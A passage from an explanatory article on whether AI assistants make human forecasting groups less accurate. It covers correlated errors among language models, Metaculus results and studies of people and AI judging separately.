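| Group median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, neither assistant made the group's median less accurate. However, one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, confused many people, who may have given the price of a bitcoin instead. When that question was excluded, the biased assistant reduced individuals' errors by 30% but nearly doubled the error of the group's median, which is the harm that critics fear. But Schoenegger and colleagues removed the question only after seeing the data, and five questions are too few to settle the matter. They conclude that AI assistance does not consistently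 make groups less accurate.

Consulting several models may not restore much independence. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives 1.3).

The 0.77 correlation overstates how much the models share the same faults. If two forecasters both give a 30% chance to events that happen 30% of the time, their errors will match exactly, even though both are perfectly calibrated. Part of the correlation therefore comes from outcomes that surprise every forecaster. A fair comparison would also measure how closely human forecasters' errors correlate on the same questions.

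Tests with right answers avoid most of that problem, but models often make the same mistakes on them too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a multiple-choice test. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, so shared errors may persist as models improve. Adding weak models can also make a group's answers worse. In the summer contest on Metaculus, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.1 against the professionals, compared with −0.3 for the best ten.

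Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Community Prediction moved slightly towards the models' later forecasts. Once Spiro accounted for both moving towards the truth, no clear effect remained. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and people use AI much more now than in early 2023.

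Combining people with AI works better when they judge separately. Berger and colleagues used ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They compared giving people the AI's advice with having a person and the AI answer separately and a second person break any ties. Answering separately was more accurate on all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes similar research in which mixed groups of people and AI models beat groups of only people or only AI models.

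These tasks had answers that researchers could check, and the AI was right 77% of the time. When it was wrong, Berger and colleagues' procedure did about 12 points worse than giving people advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. Nobody knows how often AI systems are right about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Anyone who consults an AI about that risk should write down their own estimate first, and count similar answers from three models as little more than one opinion.
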